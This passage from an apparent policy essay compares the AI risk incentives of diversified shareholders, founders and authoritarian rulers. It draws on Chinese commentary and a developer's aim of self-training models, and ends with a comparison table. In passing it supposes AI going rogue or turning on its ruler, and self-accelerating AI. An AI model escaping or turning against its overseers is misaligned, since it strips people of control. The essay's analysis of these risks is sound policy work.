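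Opinion in China also varies. In January, 人民日报 (2026), the Party's main newspaper, published a conversation in which the AI scientist Zeng Yi said it would be better to slow down slightly and ensure safety than to rush humanity into irreversible danger. But the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a safety framework in which the Chinese government warned that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. If the government took that warning literally, it would have to decide whether to allow Zhipu's plan.

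Standards are better evidence than essays because complying with them costs money. But companies would bear most of that cost, and a ruler can have many reasons to want rules that keep companies in line. Rules that also bound the police and the army would be more revealing, because the ruler would be giving up some power to keep AI under control. Disclosure rules could also help distinguish a ruler's motives. Requiring developers to report incidents only to the government would help the ruler find out about threats in time. If developers also had to publish the incidents, the public could judge the danger for itself, though this would cause the government some embarrassment.

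### Shareholder, founder and ruler

A ruler has the most to lose, but this encourages care only about events that would cause that loss. Outside checks matter because they can make up for risks a decision-maker ignores. A government can step in when a founder takes too much risk, though it often does not. When a ruler takes the same risk, the remaining checks are mostly other states and rivals for power, because the ruler runs the government. Those rivals may force the ruler to be careful, but they may also frighten the ruler into taking greater risks.

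The table compares a diversified shareholder, a founder with most of their wealth in one developer, and an authoritarian ruler who relies on AI to stay in power.

| | Diversified shareholder | Founder | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum loss | The investment, plus damage to other holdings | Most of their wealth, their career and reputation; life only in a fatal disaster | Office, property, freedom and life |
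| Events that would cause it | The company's ruin, or a disaster that hurts the whole market | The company's ruin, or a disaster that kills everyone | A coup, a revolt, an AI that turns on the ruler, or a disaster that kills everyone |
| Share of public harm counted | Whatever lowers the value of other companies | Almost none for financial reasons; more if they care about strangers | Taxes lost during the rest of the reign, and harm that causes unrest; more if they care about their people |
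| What success would bring | Higher share prices, perhaps across the economy | A larger fortune, fame and influence | A longer reign, less dependence on generals, and an advantage over other states |
| Outside checks | Limits on what fund managers can do; laws that bind the company | Courts, regulators, directors, staff, customers and the press | Rivals at home and foreign governments; weak courts and press |
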